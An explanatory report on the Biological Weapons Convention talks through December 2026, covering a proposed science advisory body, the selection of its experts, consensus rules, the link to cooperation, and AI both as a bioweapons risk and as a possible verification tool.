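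The experts considered both language models and design tools highly relevant to the treaty. They saw protein design as the most immediate concern, because a tool that designs protein drugs might also design toxins or prions (infectious proteins). But they noted that AI produces only digital designs, and that turning a design into a biological agent takes laboratories, equipment and skilled people. They knew of no reported attempt to develop a weapon with AI. They also discussed the danger of paying AI too much attention, since traditional agents may still be easier to obtain and use.

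The experts' findings on cooperation conflict. In one list, AI narrows the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, and in another, AI widens it. According to the report, the more hopeful discussion had covered access to the tools but not the money and expertise needed to run them. The pessimistic finding is therefore more realistic, at least for countries with few computer scientists.

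The report "did not attempt to formulate recommendations" and does not explain why. The most likely reason is that the organisers wanted to test how a science body might work, and no government had asked these experts for advice. Some of the experts' conclusions still come close to recommendations. They thought states could benefit from a primer on AI tools and a temporary working group of virologists, biochemists and AI specialists. They also stressed the need for continuous review of AI, which could be a standing item on such a body's agenda.

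The organisers judged the trial a success. It shows that a diverse group can write a useful report on AI in two days, but it is weaker evidence about whether a real body would work, because the organisers chose whom to invite and the meeting's rules kept speakers' identities confidential. Experts nominated by governments may find it harder to agree, particularly on subjects in which their governments have a commercial or military interest.

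### Who would sit on the body

The October 2025 draft, which Meyer wrote as a basis for agreement, keeps the hybrid model. Every state party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year. A Reporting Committee of 25 experts would then study the same topics over six days and write findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could examine narrower questions. All the experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments.

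States have found it harder to agree on how to choose the experts. In August 2026, Niger proposed that the selection should reflect "equitable geographical representation", where the existing text only asked for due regard to it. Many delegations supported the change, and only the United States did not join them. Guthrie gives no reason for the American position. One argument for looser wording is that AI expertise is concentrated in a few countries, so strict regional shares might leave the committee with weaker specialists. The Trieste organisers found qualified people in 32 countries, which is a reasonable answer to that argument.

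The draft's list of where committee members should come from has another weakness on AI. It includes research institutions, universities, biological industry companies, and defence and military organisations, but not software or AI companies, which know most about the newest models. Temporary working groups could still bring in AI developers as outside experts, but the permanent committee might have few members who could tell when they were needed.

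Outside experts also have conflicts of interest. Delegates asked what would happen if an expert failed to declare one, and whether the government that nominated them should share the blame. Some thought a rule without a penalty would be ineffective. Guthrie, who has sat on advisory committees, replied that experts who make a false declaration can lose future roles and funding, so people take the process seriously.

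### Whether the experts must agree

Under the October draft, the Review Group and the Reporting Committee would both adopt their reports by consensus, while including "different and any minority views". In February 2026 some delegations called for consensus reports, though many of them accepted that a report could set out experts' disagreements, according to CBW Events. Others worried that such tight rules would hinder the experts. Meyer and others pointed out that a scientific finding differs from a political decision.

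A government that distrusts the body has an understandable reason to want consensus, because it prevents a majority of experts from presenting a disputed claim as settled. But one expert, perhaps under pressure from their government, could hold up the whole report. Including minority views reduces that risk only if the dissenters still agree to adopt the report. Experts disagree about how much AI tools help a would-be attacker, so a report that set out both views would be more useful than one with a bland sentence everyone could accept.

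How often the body reports also matters for AI. Some states wanted annual reports, while others wanted only the five-yearly Review Conference to consider them. Under a compromise in August 2026, the Review Group would report to states every year and the Review Conference would receive a five-year compilation. Annual reports are better for a subject that changes this fast. In February 2024 the Trieste experts said a limitation of protein design tools was that they did not scale up to viruses, and thirty months later the Chair was talking about viruses designed with AI.

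The draft does not guarantee that the body would study AI. Its recommendations on science refer to "emerging and converging technologies" without naming AI, and the body's terms of reference do not name it either. The Review Conference would choose broad themes by consensus, so one state could block AI as a theme, though experts could probably still examine it under a more general heading.

### The link to cooperation

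Many delegations treat the science body and the Article X mechanism as a pair. In August 2026 they reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other. The draft cooperation mechanism would have a steering group of 20 states and a voluntary fund for projects such as training and laboratory equipment. The steering group would coordinate with the science body to find discoveries that countries could share.

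Linking the science body to cooperation protects developing countries. If states created only the science body, wealthy countries would have what they wanted and less reason to negotiate about cooperation. AI adds to this concern, because a country that cannot afford to use the new tools would still face their risks.

Because of the link, disputes that have little to do with science can hold up the science body. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals of export licences, while exporting countries want to keep the final say. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes measurable progress on science but says the transfer question was still deeply contested after the August session. Guthrie considers sanctions, a related problem, probably the hardest issue the Group faces.

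States also disagree about how to finance the cooperation fund. The United States objected to wording that would let the fund accept money from sources other than states parties. The Netherlands had said the day before that it was unlikely to contribute if the European Union could not. India pointed out that the fund had already gone from compulsory to voluntary contributions in the search for consensus.

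Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether another forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Science advice could help to investigate alleged use. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so states would not have to balance two mechanisms, but many developing countries would lose the main thing they hope to gain from the talks.

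### AI as a tool for verification

States have mostly discussed AI as a danger or as a benefit to share. The United States has also proposed using it for verification. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering an AI verification system. He did not explain how the system would work. The announcement was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had remained sceptical of inspections.

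That scepticism was evident in the Group's debate of December 2023. International inspectors described their work on nuclear and chemical weapons, and Russia and China were among the countries that supported some form of routine industry inspection. The United States doubted that this would be worthwhile for biology, partly because so many facilities do life-science research, according to an IDSA article (2024). For comparison, before the pandemic the chemical weapons inspectorate carried out 241 facility inspections a year.

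SIPRI (2026) sees potential for AI to strengthen laboratory oversight, export controls and countries' reporting under the treaty. It notes that laboratories now produce more records, and more detailed ones, as they move from paper to digital systems. The Trieste experts similarly thought that AI could identify suspicious patterns of purchases. They also thought it could summarise countries' confidence-building reports if governments were willing to share them in a common digital space.

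They also noted that such monitoring would probably not reveal intent, which is its main limit. This is a serious problem for the BWC in particular, because whether an activity violates Article I depends on its purpose. An AI system could suggest where to look, but people would still have to ask questions and perhaps visit. A government accused on the basis of a model's output would also want to know how the model had reached it, and Russia or Iran would be unlikely to trust a system that the United States had built and run.

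AI may eventually make checks cheaper, but governments would still have to accept them, and the negotiations are unlikely to settle that soon. The October draft would pass verification to a new working group, which would consider how new science might help or undermine it and report by the Eleventh Review Conference, due in 2032. In August 2026 the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding" in this part of the text. India wanted any verification to apply equally to all states parties.

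### Where the negotiations stood in December 2026

The Group's December 2025 session ended with about half of the draft report agreed. Delegates had reached page 21 of 29, and the revised version grew to 33 pages (CBW Events). States then moved five of the August 2026 meeting days to February, when they agreed that compulsory contributions would pay for the Reporting Committee's experts (CBW Events). This should make it easier for people from poorer countries to take part. But the Russian delegation described that week's work on the science text as only a "first reading", which Meyer firmly rejected (CBW Events).

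At the start of the August 2026 session, delegates reopened paragraphs they had accepted in informal talks, and Meyer ended the first day early. Small groups, including one on science led by Pakistan, made better progress later in the week.

| Part of the science mechanism | Position after the August 2026 session |
|---|---|
| Reports | Agreed: annual reports to states and a five-year compilation |
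| Temporary working groups | Agreed that states may set them up for a specific time |
| Topics for the Review Group | Overall paragraph agreed |
| Reporting Committee | Three paragraphs on its composition agreed, including how to fill vacancies |
| Chair and vice-chairs | Mostly agreed, with two points open |
| Role of consensus | Set aside for later |

By the end of the session, delegates had accepted 93.5 per cent of the whole report, either formally or in informal talks. The Group was further from success than this figure suggests, because the remaining text included the hardest questions, such as sanctions and the role of consensus. Even formal agreement on a paragraph was provisional until states accepted the whole document.

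According to Guthrie, Iran and Russia were the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the direction of the talks. A week before the August session, the two countries' ministers had agreed to cooperate more closely in several forums, including the BWC. The United States was also an obstacle that week, holding out on the choice of experts and outside donors and proposing to delete the reference to China's Tianjin guidelines.

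Leonardo Bencini, who had presided over the 2022 Conference, remained optimistic, but on his last working day in Geneva he warned delegates that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding" and years of work might have been in vain. Guthrie doubted that many states would pay for another four years of talks that might produce nothing.

The final session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons. He also noted that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess science, The Brussels Times reported in *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). The session was due to end on 11 December, and the annual Meeting of States Parties was to follow from 14 to 16 December.

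Even if states agreed on the science body that week, the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027, would still have to approve it, unless states called a special conference sooner. Meyer wanted the report written so that the 2027 Conference could put parts of it into effect immediately. Otherwise, he warned, states might start yet another process in 2027 and have to wait until 2032 to act on its results.
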